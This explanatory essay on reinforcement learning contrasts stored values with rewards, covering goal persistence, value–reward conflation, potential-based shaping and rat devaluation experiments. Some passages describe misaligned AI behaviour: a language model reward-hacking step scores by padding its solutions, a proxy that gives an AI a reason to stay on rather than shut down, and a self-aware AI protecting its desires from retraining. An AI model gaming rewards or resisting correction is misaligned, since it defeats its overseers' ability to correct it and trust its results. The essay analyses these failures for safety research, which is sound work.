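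These views may be closer than they sound. A planner also uses a model to find routes and gets the value of outcomes from a separate source, so long-range reasoning is compatible with a value function that scores where the plan ends up. It is harder to explain what keeps that score accurate when the outcome is decades away, because no prediction can be checked in the meantime and so there is no error to learn from. Byrnes answers that people mostly work toward such distant outcomes for more immediate, social reasons. For example, someone saving for a car is proud to tell friends about it, so each step is rewarding in itself.

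That explains the motivation, but it weakens the link to the stated end. If the friends' approval keeps saving attractive, saving would stay attractive even if the car turned out to be worthless, as long as the friends still approved. Constant editing ties a stored value to whatever the reward function rewards, which may not be the end the person would name.

### Frozen values

Many AI systems stop learning when their developers release them. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this "train-then-fix". Their examples include AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with a fixed policy, and systems that steered stratospheric balloons. Byrnes similarly says that language models receive no reinforcement-learning reward in use, except perhaps from occasional user ratings.

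If the agent at the fork had stopped learning before the food spoiled, its value for going left would stay at 8.1 no matter how many trips it made. Its table would still contain an expectation of 10 for the food, and each meal would fall short of it, but no process would use the difference to update the table. Some systems don't keep even the expectation. Designers often use a critic only to train a policy and can discard it after training, which leaves the system, like the distilled student, with no expectation to compare with outcomes.

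A frozen system may still respond to changes that appear in its input, such as hunger. Its developers can also retrain it, but people then have to notice the problem and decide what to reward. Some systems need no correction. Behdin and colleagues mention a checkers program that has provably solved the game, so further learning couldn't improve it.

Advocates of continual learning argue that most systems should keep learning wherever a reward signal is available, because the world is too large and changeable to learn once and for all. Goals can change too, for instance when regulations or a company's priorities shift. Since 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft has matched drivers to riders with a system that updates its value estimates from the results of each match, which has brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, collects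 new feedback and updates its policy about every two hours. After it switched to this method, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted rose by 28%.

However, live learning makes a system's values harder to check. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) notes that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single model that stays the same. A developer who has tested a stored value before release can't assume it will be the same a month later. Little is known about how the goals of such models shift. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* proposes studying this by training a model to have conflicting goals in different contexts and then triggering all of those goals at once.

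### Goals left over from earlier training

Even extensive further learning doesn't always remove an outdated value. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents had one such goal, while others trained on a first goal for 3 million steps and then on a second for another 3 million. The main analysis covers 108 agents, each with its own training history. Brown and Young then tested every agent in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 mazes.

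The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Excluding near-ties, a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. The preferences also reflected all of an agent's training. One agent learned to pursue a blue diamond and then a red cross. Afterward it still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although they had earned it no reward during the second stage. Agents trained in two stages showed the same pattern on average.

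Early goals also affected what agents learned later. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the feature values until the goal object's total reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version, that level is 2, all values start at 0, and the goal's two features share any increase equally.

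| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, the first stage gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. When the red cross becomes the goal, it already has a value of 1 because it is red, so red and cross split the missing 1 and gain 0.5 each. Diamond keeps its value because the second stage has no diamonds. The last row shows why the order matters when two goals share a feature. Otherwise, the order makes no difference in this version, and Brown and Young found no strong effect of order in those cases either.

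The full model, which allows some features to count more than others, was fitted to 298 agents, including some that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It predicted the agents' choices much better than a version that used only the last goal (an average error of 0.151 against 0.204). A version that ignored the order of the training stages had an error of 0.153, so the agents' choices depended far more on what they had trained on than on the order of training.

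The study used one kind of network, one training method and at most two stages, with a single run for each training history. Its results also apply more to old ends than to old means, because the diamond earned its own reward in the first stage. But they show that an agent can learn a new goal well and keep an old one that the reward function no longer supports. The model implies that the diamond's value would have fallen if the second-stage mazes had contained diamonds that earned no reward.

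### What stops correction

The diamond's value survived because the agent never met a diamond during the second stage. An agent that chooses its own route can create the same situation. After its three trips to the spoiled food, the agent at the fork stored 4.05 for going left, though the true value was 0. It then turned right, so the error stayed in the table. The error does little harm as long as the water stays good.

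Swapping the rooms' exits causes more trouble, because good food now lies to the right. The agent keeps going left to the water, and its value for that path falls from 8.1 toward the correct value, 4.86. Its stored value for going right is also 4.86, left over from before the change. The value for going left never drops below 4.86, so an agent that always takes the higher-valued path never finds the food or corrects its value for going right.

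Occasional random actions would let the agent discover where the lamp room now leads. If it acts randomly on one trip in ten, it turns right on one trip in twenty. The first right turn raises only the lamp room's value. The second raises the value of going right to 5.67, which is enough for the agent to start choosing right. Two right turns take about 40 trips on average. Replay could reduce that number, but only after the agent had made the discovery.

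Correction also stops when a reward is no longer surprising. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes calls this "Finders Keepers". A child learns that candy predicts a pleasant reward and comes to want candy. Years later, they learn that certain brain signals predict that reward equally well. They don't come to want the signals, because they already expect the reward and there is no prediction error left to learn from. Similarly, the cross in the red cross example could gain little value because red already had it. Learning can therefore make an agent's predictions accurate without settling which of several things that occur together the agent values.

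An agent that understands how it learns might also try to prevent the correction. Byrnes wouldn't mind if his brain gradually switched his preference from chocolate ice cream to strawberry, but he would mind very much if it made him stop loving his children. He expects that an AI that can plan and is aware of its own training would by default try to protect its current desires from change, unless it had also come to want the changes to continue.

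## What happens when a stored value is used as a reward

The agent treats a stored value as an estimate of future reward, so later learning can correct it. If a designer copies that value into the reward function, learning leaves the copy fixed and adjusts the agent's other values to fit it.

The key room in the two-route example has a stored value of 9. Suppose the agent can now also wait there. If the 9 is a value, waiting one step is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and going on to the food is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent goes on. If the 9 is a reward, the agent collects it for every step it spends in the room. Going on to the food then earns 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18, but waiting forever earns

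9 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.9² × 9 + … = 90

So the agent stays in the key room and never eats.

A stored value shares one effect with a reward. In temporal-difference learning, reaching a state with a higher value than expected strengthens the action that led there, which may be why rats press a lever for a light that has only ever signaled food. But the effect fades once the agent expects to reach that state, and the agent gains nothing by staying in it.

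### Counting one meal three times

Even an agent that never waits gets the wrong total, because a reward function made of stored values adds them up at every step. This is the double counting that Arbital warns about. On the left path, the agent collects 8.1 at the fork, 9 in the key room and 10 at the food. After discounting, each comes to 8.1, so the total is 24.3, which counts a single meal three times.

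When stored values are used as rewards, the agent counts the meal more times on a longer route. Suppose a detour from the fork passes through two rooms before it reaches the same food. Under the true reward, the detour is worth 7.29 and the direct path 8.1. Under stored values, the detour is worth 29.97 and the direct path 24.3, so the agent takes the detour.

An ordinary value learner avoids this error because each update uses only one stored value, that of the next state, to estimate all the reward that follows.

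### A world with three states

Marklund and colleagues show how much harm using a stored value as a reward can do in a world with only three states. The reward at each step is 0 in the common state, −1 in the intermediate state, and a large number, M, in the final goal state. At each step the agent can try to move or stay. Its attempts to leave the common state succeed with a small probability, ε. Moving from the intermediate state always leads to the final goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state.

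A policy's score is its average reward per step over the long run, without discounting. Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the intermediate state and one at the final goal. Each cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step, the best possible score. The worst policy is to enter the intermediate state and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

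Suppose a designer knows that the intermediate state leads to the final goal, and so gives that state a reward of 5 during training as a proxy for the true reward. Under this proxy, the cycle earns 105/102, or about 1.03, per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays in the intermediate state, which is the worst available policy under the true reward.

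The final goal is still worth twenty times as much as the intermediate state under the proxy. But the agent gets more proxy reward by staying in the intermediate state, because it can spend every step there and can reach the final goal only about once in 102 steps.

### How little conflation is enough

To measure how far a proxy mixes up reward and value, Marklund and colleagues define a degree of conflation, β. A proxy r̂ has degree β if, for some positive number c and some number k,

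c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

Here r is the true reward and V is each state's value under the best policy. The constants c and k appear because rescaling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policy is best. The degree is greater than 0 and at most 1, and at 1 the proxy is pure value.

Without discounting, total future reward can grow forever, so V has to be a relative value, meaning the expected total by which future rewards exceed the long-run average. Only differences in V between states matter, so we can set V to 0 in the common state.

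| State | True reward | Relative value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate state | −1 | 97.06 | 5 |
| Final goal | 100 | 99.03 | 100 |

The intermediate state is almost as valuable as the final goal because it is one step away, so even a small share of its value outweighs its penalty. The proxy in the table has a degree of only about 0.06. By a condition that Marklund and colleagues derive, staying becomes the better choice once the intermediate state's proxy reward exceeds about 0.99, at a degree of about 0.02. A proxy made of 98% true reward and 2% value is therefore near the threshold for producing the worst policy.

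Their first theorem extends this result to any degree of conflation β above 0, however small, within this world. If the proxy is conflated to at least that degree, M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that is best by the proxy has a true average of −1. The proof uses an ε below β/3 and an M above 9/β². For a β of 0.06, that means an ε below 0.02 and an M above 2,500. The example already fails with an M of 100, so these conditions are much stricter than necessary.

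The theorem shows that no fixed degree of conflation is safe across all versions of this world. Some conflation can still be harmless in a given version. With M and ε fixed as in the example, a degree of 0.01 does no damage.

### Learning rewards from people's choices

A designer may deliberately add value to a reward function to give the agent more frequent guidance. Value can also enter by accident when a system learns the reward function from people's choices. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a robot on a grid with treasure in one corner. A person watches two short walks, neither of which reaches the treasure. Only the treasure carries a reward, so a person judging by reward alone should be indifferent, but a real person would probably choose the walk that heads toward the treasure.

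The standard method assumes that people compare only the rewards within each sequence:

P(first chosen) = σ(rewards in first − rewards in second)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a difference into a probability. Marklund and colleagues assume that people also consider where each sequence ends, and so add the value of its last state:

P(first chosen) = σ([rewards + final value] in first − [rewards + final value] in second)

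Suppose a person compares single steps from the same starting state. The starting rewards cancel, so the choice depends only on the values of the two states reached. Because the standard method has no term for value, it attributes the preference to reward. Their second theorem states that the learned reward function then equals the value function, apart from a constant, so the degree of conflation is 1.

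In the three-state world, the method would learn a reward for the intermediate state that is 97.06 higher than the common state's. Staying there would earn 97.06 per step by the learned reward, against about 1.92 for the cycle. By the third theorem, the agent gets a true average of −1 whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is just over 1.01 when ε is 0.01. The cycle is worthwhile only if M exceeds 1, so this condition holds in nearly every version of the world in which the final goal is worth pursuing.

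These two theorems assume unlimited data, comparisons that link all the states, and people who choose exactly as the second formula describes. When people compare longer sequences, the method learns a mixture of reward and value, and Marklund and colleagues expect the same failure but do not prove it in general. The proof in their extended version works for whatever values the person holds, even mistaken ones. If Alice chose vegetables because of a mistaken belief about their health benefits, an assistant trained this way would treat vegetables as an end even after she learned the truth.

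The choices may contain enough information to avoid the mistake. If the learner knows which states lead where, it can subtract the value of the next state, as the inspector did with the table of values for the fork. For the intermediate state, this gives 97.06 − 99.03 + 0.97 = −1, its true reward. Van Roy describes a more general remedy, which is to use the second formula and learn the reward and value functions together.

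### Where the failure might occur

The first theorem covers only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues leave a broader one to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real reward functions, which are unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. They expect trouble wherever the agent can't often revisit high-reward states but can often revisit some high-value states whose own reward is well below average.

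In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and others with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there. The player has to climb the ladder on the way to a key, and finishing the level ends the game. A recording shows that the learned reward was high as the agent climbed, which suggests a conflation of instrumental and terminal value, though one game can't show how common the problem is.

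They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then builds up to longer periods. If the learned reward function rewards each short success, the reward stops once the patient is cured, so the therapist gets the most reward by repeating the first exercise forever. Similarly, if people want an AI system to shut itself down and the proxy rewards steps toward shutdown, the system has a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps.

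### Paying for progress

Designers have known about this danger since at least 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to its destination. The agent learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded whenever it approached the destination but was not penalized when it moved away.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed potential-based shaping, which charges the agent for moving away. As Wiewiora (2003) explains in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds an extra reward to every move from s to s′:

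extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential can be a stored value. The agent's extra reward is then only the discounted change in that value from one step to the next. If the agent waits in the key room, the extra reward is 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9, a small penalty. Without discounting, the extra reward for waiting would be zero.

Over a whole trip, nearly everything cancels:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

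The total depends only on where the agent starts, so for trips from the fork, shaping subtracts 8.1 from every policy's score and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged. The table compares shaping with using the stored values as the reward. In the table, the trip ends once the agent has eaten or drunk.

| Behavior from the fork | True reward | Stored values as reward | True reward plus shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
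| Left to the food | 8.1 | 24.3 | 0 |
| By the detour to the food | 7.29 | 29.97 | −0.81 |
| Right to the water | 4.86 | 17.82 | −3.24 |
| Left, then wait in the key room forever | 0 | 89.1 | −8.1 |

When the stored values are the reward, the worst behavior ranks first, because the total depends on how long the agent spends in high-value states. Shaping leaves the ranking unchanged, including in the three-state world. If the relative values are the potential and there is no discounting, shaping adds 97.06 + 1.97 − 99.03 = 0 over each full cycle and 0 for staying, so the averages remain 0.97 for cycling and −1 for staying.

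Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this works for any bounded potential, even a badly chosen one. According to *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025), Ng and colleagues suggested using the optimal value function as the potential, but a designer who already had that function would not need to train the agent. Adamczyk and colleagues instead use the agent's current value estimates, multiplied by a scale factor. They prove that learning still converges if the factor is small (below about 0.05 for a discount of 0.9). In 40 Atari games, a factor of about 2, which is outside the range the proof covers, sped up learning and worked best overall.

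If the potential is the optimal value function, the true reward plus shaping for a single action is r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is also the prediction error in temporal-difference learning. This is called the action's advantage. Going left has an advantage of 0, and going right has an advantage of −3.24, the amount the agent loses by going right. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and others showing that an agent can safely use the exact advantage as its reward, but that agents did poorly with a learned approximation. One likely reason is that the approximation's errors don't cancel over a trip, so an agent can collect them as reward.

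Wiewiora proves that potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting a Q-learner with higher stored values. The proof compares two learners that have the same experiences. One receives the shaping rewards, and the other instead starts with the potential Φ(s) added to the value of every action in each state s. Their values change by the same amounts throughout learning. They also choose actions in the same way if their choices depend only on differences between action values, which is true of nearly all common action-selection rules.

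At the fork, the second learner might start by valuing both paths at 8.1. If its learning rate is 0.5, one trip to the right lowers that path's value to 6.48, and the learner then prefers the left. A learner starting from 0 needs three trips down the left path before that path's value rises. If the food has spoiled, the second learner's starting values are wrong, but further trips correct them. Potential-based shaping thus gives the agent a cached value as a first guess, whereas adding the cached value to the reward function gives the agent something new to pursue.

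### Step scores in language models

Developers face the same choice when they train language models to solve problems in steps. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a model that scored each step of a solution to a math problem. They trained it by marking a step correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. Each score therefore worked much like a stored value, because it estimated whether the solution could still succeed.

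When a small language model received this score as a reward at every step, on top of a reward for a correct final answer, it learned to pad its solutions with many short, useless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. Its accuracy on a standard math test fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2%. Training with only the reward for correct answers instead raised accuracy to 30.6%.

Gao and colleagues then used the difference between the scores of neighboring steps as the reward. Accuracy was 30.7%, so the change prevented the damage but barely improved on rewarding correct answers alone. Their formula differs from the 1999 one because it subtracts the next step's score from the current one. The total still includes the first step's score, and the proof that shaping preserves the best policy doesn't strictly apply. But the later scores cancel, so padding no longer increases the total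 reward.

Another remedy is to stop adding scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained on the sum of its step scores learned to write high-scoring preliminary thoughts without solving the problem. They replaced the sum with the lowest score among the remaining steps, which a model can't raise by adding more high-scoring steps. Training on the sum collapsed almost immediately. Training on the minimum matched the results of rewarding correct answers, and took only 30% as many training steps. The scores came from human judgments of whether each step was correct, so they were less like stored values than Gao and colleagues' scores were, but adding them up caused a similar problem.

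*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses the 1999 formula with a variable discount. Its potential is the share of trial continuations that reach the right answer, and the discount falls from 1 toward 0.9 as a passage gets longer. If a model already has an 80% chance of success, the potential term for a long passage that makes no progress is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08. Compared with training on final answers alone, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the models used about 30% fewer tokens. Because the discount varies, the method no longer guarantees the same best policy as the original reward. Ai and colleagues accept this deliberately because the original reward ignored length and they wanted shorter solutions.

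The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every added shaping reward gives the model something new to exploit. The warning is fair for step scores and approximate methods, but it doesn't apply to exact potential-based shaping, which can't make a worse policy score higher than a better one.

### Telling a shortcut from an end

Suppose two agents each store a 9 for the key room, with no record of why. One uses the 9 as a value and the other uses it as a reward. At the fork, each compares its stored numbers and goes left. Neither considers the food or works out a route, so the runtime test gives the same result for both.

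The first agent passes through the room on its way to the food, while the second stays in the room. If the food spoils, further trips lower the 9 that the first agent assigns to the room. The second agent's 9 doesn't change, and further learning raises the value it assigns to whatever leads to the room.

However, waiting in the room does not show that an agent treats the room as an end. If the first agent has already learned that the food is spoiled, it may also wait, because it now expects nothing from leaving and its stored value for the room is still 9. Each uneventful step then turns out to be worth less than the agent predicted. With a learning rate of 0.5, the stored value falls by 5% per step and is below the lamp room's 5.4 after ten steps, whereas a reward of 9 would not fall.

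So even when an agent acts without working out any values, later optimization can show whether a stored value is a shortcut or an end. The agent revises a shortcut's value when it stops predicting reward, whereas it revises its other values to serve an end. By this standard, the key room is a means for the first agent and an end for the second, although the designer got both numbers from the same calculation.

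Whether something is a means or an end also depends on who is optimizing. Vegetables can be a means for Alice and an end for the assistant that learned from her choices. Marklund and colleagues mention a similar idea from evolutionary biology. Animals seem to have built-in desires for food and play, though both are only indirectly related to genetic fitness. If food is rewarding in itself when an animal learns, it is an end for the animal, even though natural selection favored the desire for food because of what eating leads to.

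Values can be classified this way only when there is some optimization to observe. A frozen agent never revises its stored numbers, and a distilled policy that stores only the action "go left" has no number for the key room to serve as either a value or a reward.

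## Devaluation experiments with animals

A programmer can check whether a number belongs to an agent's reward function or its value function, but nobody can check this in a rat. To find out whether a rat presses a lever for the sake of food, psychologists change how good the food is and see whether the pressing changes. This is the reward revaluation from the two-route example, called devaluation when the food gets worse.

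### Testing without food

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first devaluation experiment, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. In a separate phase, the experimenters let them eat the pellets and then injected the rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. After several such pairings, the rats ate fewer pellets. A second group got the pellets and injections at different times, so they had no reason to connect the two. Finally, both groups could press the lever again, which no longer delivered pellets. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed it less than the second group did.

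Psychologists call a test without food an extinction test. If pellets had arrived, the rats would have tasted them after pressing, and even an agent relying entirely on cached values would have learned to stop, as the agent at the fork did after three trips to the spoiled food. Without pellets, the lever is equally useless to both groups, so any difference between them must come from what they learned earlier.

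The illness might have put the rats off food in general or off the test box. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes how Adams and Dickinson controlled for this by also giving rats a second food that arrived whatever the rats did. The rats pressed the lever less when the experimenters had devalued the food earned by pressing it than when they had devalued the free food.

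A rat that presses less has therefore combined two things it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are now bad. This is good evidence that the pellets' current worth affects its choice, but weaker evidence that the rat works anything out at the lever. An agent with a successor representation would also pass the test, as would one that had updated its cached values by replay after the illness.

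### Short and long training

Adams reported in 1982 that long training could remove this sensitivity. Rats made either 100 or 500 rewarded presses before the devaluation. In the test, rats trained with 100 presses pressed less if they had learned to dislike the food, but rats trained with 500 pressed as much whether or not they had learned to dislike it. Psychologists call an action that persists in this way a habit.

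Daw and colleagues built their model of two controllers to explain this pattern. But the number of presses can't fully explain it. Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form when the animal no longer experiences a link between how much it presses and how much food it gets. Early in training, a rat's pressing rate varies, and the amount of food it gets varies with it. A practiced rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer sees what difference pressing makes. Consistent with this idea, rats also form habits after little training if pressing faster brings them hardly any extra food.

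Having a choice of actions also affects sensitivity to devaluation. Colwill and Rescorla found that rats stayed sensitive despite long training if they had been able to choose between actions that led to different foods. Klossek and colleagues describe a follow-up by Kosaki and Dickinson. Two groups of rats received similar amounts of two foods, but one group earned each food with its own lever, while the other earned one food and got the other free. After long training, only the group with a choice was still sensitive.

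Klossek and colleagues found a similar difference in 42 children aged three and four, who touched pictures of butterflies on a screen to play clips from two cartoons. The researchers devalued one cartoon by showing its clips repeatedly. Children who had trained with both butterflies side by side then preferred the butterfly that played the other cartoon. Children who had trained with one butterfly at a time showed no such preference, although their training had lasted only about six minutes.

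Rats can also be insensitive to devaluation early in training. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, devalued the food after 2, 8 or 16 days of lever training, and only the rats trained for 8 days pressed less. The groups had just 10 or 11 rats each, but the result doesn't fit a simple progression from planning to habit.

Even when long training makes an action persist after the food is devalued, the rat need not value the action for itself. It might rely on a cached value for pressing, as Daw and colleagues propose. The sight of the lever might also trigger the press directly, like the entry "go left" in a distilled policy. Adams suggested that a well-trained rat still represents the food, but only as something good, without its particular taste. Illness turns a rat against a taste, so it would leave this representation unchanged.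 In all three cases, the rat would keep pressing in a test without food.

### Looking for the same effect in people

Researchers have found this effect very hard to produce in people. In the best-known success, Tricomi and colleagues (2009) trained 31 participants to press keys for two snacks, some for one day and others for three. Each participant then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterward, those with one day's training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days' training kept pressing.

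In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failed attempts to produce habits by long training, two of which used the snack task. In another of the five, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group had 6 training trials and the other had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. The longer training did not make students more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist.

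Two later teams, led by Pool and by Gera, repeated the snack experiment and also found no effect of training length. But most of their participants in both groups kept pressing for the snack they had just eaten. Both teams concluded that one day of training on the task is enough to produce habits.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer the simpler explanation that these people still wanted the snack. They knew they would not have to eat it immediately and may have been saving it for later. The team therefore used money instead of food, and devalued one of the two rewards by turning it into a loss. Among 107 participants, three days of training produced no more persistence than one day, and most people adapted to the change. In these results and in the data from Pool's and Gera's teams, people were more likely to keep responding if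 the devaluation had worked less well on them.

Any argument from persistence can have the same problem, since an agent may keep acting just because the outcome still has some value to it.

These failures don't show that people lack stored values or habits. People may form habits and override them when they have time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite work by Hardwick and others in which people responded habitually when they had to answer fast but adapted when they had longer to prepare. Laboratory training may also be too short. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, repetition made people's responses feel more automatic but did not make them less sensitive to a change in the outcome's worth. The paper suggests that a measurable effect might take weeks or months of practice. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction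 in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report that the other standard test, in which a response that used to earn a reward now prevents it, also failed to detect habits in people.

### Working for a cue after the food is spoiled

The lever experiments concern actions, but the key room in the original puzzle is more like a cue, a sight or sound that comes before food. If a rat will work just to see or hear such a cue, psychologists call it a conditioned reinforcer.

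A rat might work for a cue because it expects food to follow, in which case the cue is a means. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) tested this explanation in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus*. As Rigoli (2026) describes the procedure in *On the origin of the reward function*, the rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then devalued the sugar water with lithium chloride. Even after this, the rats pressed a lever that produced only the cue.

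This is stronger evidence for a stored value than an old habit of pressing would be. The rats had not practiced this action for food, so the lever could not have triggered a habit. The cue must have made the new action worth learning.

Second-order conditioning provides a further test by adding a cue one step further from the food. In an experiment by Rescorla, rats first learned that a light came before food. They then heard a tone before the light, without food, and came to respond to the tone as well. After Rescorla devalued the food, the rats stopped responding to the light but continued to respond to the tone.

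A planner would have lost interest in both cues, because the tone leads to the light and the light leads to the food. The rats' behavior doesn't match this, nor does it match that of an agent with only cached values, which would have kept responding to both.

| After the food is devalued | First cue (light) | Second cue (tone) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | falls | falls |
| Agent with cached values only | stays | stays |
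| Rats' learned response to the cue | fell | stayed |
| Rats' work to obtain the cue | stayed | not tested |

The result for the first cue depends on how the experimenter measures it. Rats stop responding to the cue when it appears, but they will work to make it appear. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015) reports a similar split. Rats that approached the cue itself kept doing so after devaluation, unlike rats that approached the place where food arrived.

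Rigoli concludes that the first cue is both a means to food and valuable in itself, while the second is valuable in itself but not a means. Rescorla's experiment doesn't establish that the second cue is valuable in itself. It measured a response that the tone triggers, and the rats may have linked the tone directly to that response without giving the tone any value. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to devalue the food and then test whether rats will work for the tone.

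### Whether the cue has become an end

Rigoli wants to explain where the reward function comes from. Some ends are innate, such as food for a hungry animal. Others, he argues, are acquired in two steps. First, a cue that comes before food gains a cached value. Then, when the animal makes decisions, that cached value enters its reward function, and the animal seeks the cue for its own sake. Rigoli thinks this may have evolved because working out how every choice leads to food or safety takes too much computation. Someone who seeks money for its own sake, for example, doesn't have to figure out each time what it will buy.

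He anticipates the objection that a cached value can't, by definition, enter the reward function. He replies that this definition is too strict because it rules out in advance that animals learn their reward functions. The reply seems fair, but it only shows that his account is possible. He then takes the fact that the rats worked for the cue as proof that the cue's cached value became part of their reward function.

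A simpler agent, such as a rat that plans only one step ahead (like the one-step searcher at the fork), would also press the lever after the food had lost its worth. It could work out that the lever produces the cue and then read the cue's stored value, even though that value had never entered its reward function. Both accounts predict Parkinson and colleagues' result, which shows only that something stored makes the cue worth working for.

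The two accounts differ over what happens when the cue repeatedly comes without food. As with the two agents that stored a 9 for the key room, the cue's number should fall if it is an estimate of future reward, but not if it is a fixed part of the reward function. Rigoli uses the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard learning rule, to describe how cues gain value, and this rule would produce such a fall.

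Animals gradually stop working for a cue that no longer comes with any innate reward. This favors the view that the cue's cached value is a shortcut. It also means that the cue has value regardless of what it leads to, but only in the short term.

Rigoli points out that a cue may keep some of its value even after an animal stops working for it. When an animal has stopped responding to a cue in one box, the response often comes back in a different box or after some time. He adds that people mostly acquire their ethical values by the end of adolescence and then keep them. But an animal that had learned "no food follows the cue here" would also respond again in a different place, because a stored value can depend on the place. Rigoli also acknowledges that no one has established whether animals start working for a cue again in the same way.

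Rigoli lists several other gaps. He suggests, by analogy with lever pressing, that animals may need long training before they will work for a cue whose food has been devalued. Holland found that rats' responses to a food signal stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extended training. This counts against a close analogy, though Holland did not test whether rats would work for the signal. Researchers also haven't determined whether animals seek a signal of safety for itself or only because no shock follows. Nobody has shown that abstract aims such as generosity can gain value the way a light does.

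*Preconditioned cues have no value* tests whether a cue has cached value by whether an animal will work for it, and cites Parkinson and colleagues' result in support. The paper's reviewers questioned this test, asking why an animal would not also work for a cue whose value it computes from a model.

Evidence from brain damage is also mixed. Rigoli cites a 2008 study by Burke and others in which rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, could still seek a cue for its own value but not for the food it predicted. If this is right, the cue's two kinds of value depend on different brain systems. But in an earlier study by Pears and others, rats with damage to the same region failed to learn an action that produced a cue. The cue's own value, if intact, should have been enough for them to learn it.

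Rigoli also proposes that people can acquire ends that never had a cached value, by copying what others seek. In one experiment, children aged three to five worked harder for plastic discs only after watching other children receive them. Rigoli takes this as the best evidence so far that people can adopt an end from others. But the children might have thought the discs were useful for something.

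### A cue that changes with the body's needs

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, reversed the usual test by making an unpleasant outcome desirable. Whenever a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The rats found it disgusting and learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever signaled sugar water, which they liked, and a third signaled nothing.

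After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt deficiency, a state they had never been in. The next day, the levers appeared without any salt or sugar. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it came out, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behavior toward the other two levers didn't change. Several days after their salt levels had recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever.

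An ordinary cached value can't explain this. The rats had had only bad experiences with the salt lever, so its stored value should have stayed negative until they tasted salt in their new state. A stored value can change at once with a bodily state such as hunger, but only if past training covered that state.

Rats would produce this result if they stored what the lever predicts separately from how good that outcome is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the salt lever has a stored prediction of 0.9 for salt, and salt is worth −10 to a rat that has enough of it and 10 to one that lacks it. When a rat becomes short of salt, the lever's value changes from 0.9 × −10 = −9 to 0.9 × 10 = 9 without new learning. A successor representation works in the same way, so the experiment doesn't show that the rats worked out a route.

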